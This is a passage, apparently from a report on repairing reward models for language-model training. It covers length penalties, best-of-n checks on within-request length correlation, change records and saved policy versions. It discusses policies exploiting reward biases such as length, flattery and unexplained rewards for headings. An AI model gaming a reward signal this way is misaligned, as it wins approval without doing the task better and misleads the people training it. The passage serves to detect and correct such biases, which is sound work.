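| 95% accurate, 200 words | 90% accurate, 600 words | −0.15 | +0.58 |
| 100% accurate, 450 words | 90% accurate, 150 words | +0.80 | +0.25 |
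| 95% accurate, 500 words, with a useful explanation | 95% accurate, 300 words, without it | +0.20 | −0.17 |

The edit corrects the first ranking and leaves the second unchanged, but it reverses the third, which had been correct. The developer has learned before training a policy that the model needs a separate attribute for explanation.

Developers already do part of this. Fein and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues ran their models on general benchmarks, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their fitting procedure to protect correctly ranked pairs. But a benchmark average can hide a reversal like the one in the third row, and none of these researchers went back to the original judges to ask about the pairs whose order had changed.

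Sensitivity analysis has to include the trained policy as well as the scores. To see whether a range such as 40 to 90 words per point needs narrowing, the developer could train small policies at 40, 60 and 90 and compare the accuracy, length, headings and expressed confidence of their outputs. Lamparth and colleagues did something similar, training policies with no length penalty and with two strengths of penalty, four times each. They recommend checking a repair against at least two starting policies and measuring confidence and flattery as well as the targeted bias. However, the penalties they tested did not come from a range stated by a client.

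When full training is too expensive, a developer can generate many answers to each request and look at the ones that score highest. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 answers per request. An older correction for length had reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all requests taken together. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.12 after the correction and 0.10 before it. The correlation within a request is more relevant to training, because a policy gains reward by beating other answers to the same request. Fein and colleagues' own method reduced it to 0.04.

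Analysts can also keep a record of each change and the reason for it. In the example, an entry would give the old and new coefficients, the client's rate of 60 words a point, the pairs the developer retested and the unexplained reward for headings. Someone who later removes that reward would then know to check whether the length penalty is still the right size. Baldo and colleagues keep a partial record of this kind. Their list describes each penalty and notes when the system added and dropped it, but no person gives or approves the reasons. Their study didn't test whether keeping a record improves corrections.

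The record should also identify the version of the policy that the developer saved before the edit. Phillips could restore Wilmot's old numbers without losing anything, but a developer who restores an old coefficient still has a policy trained on the new one. The developer may need to return to the saved version to undo that training.
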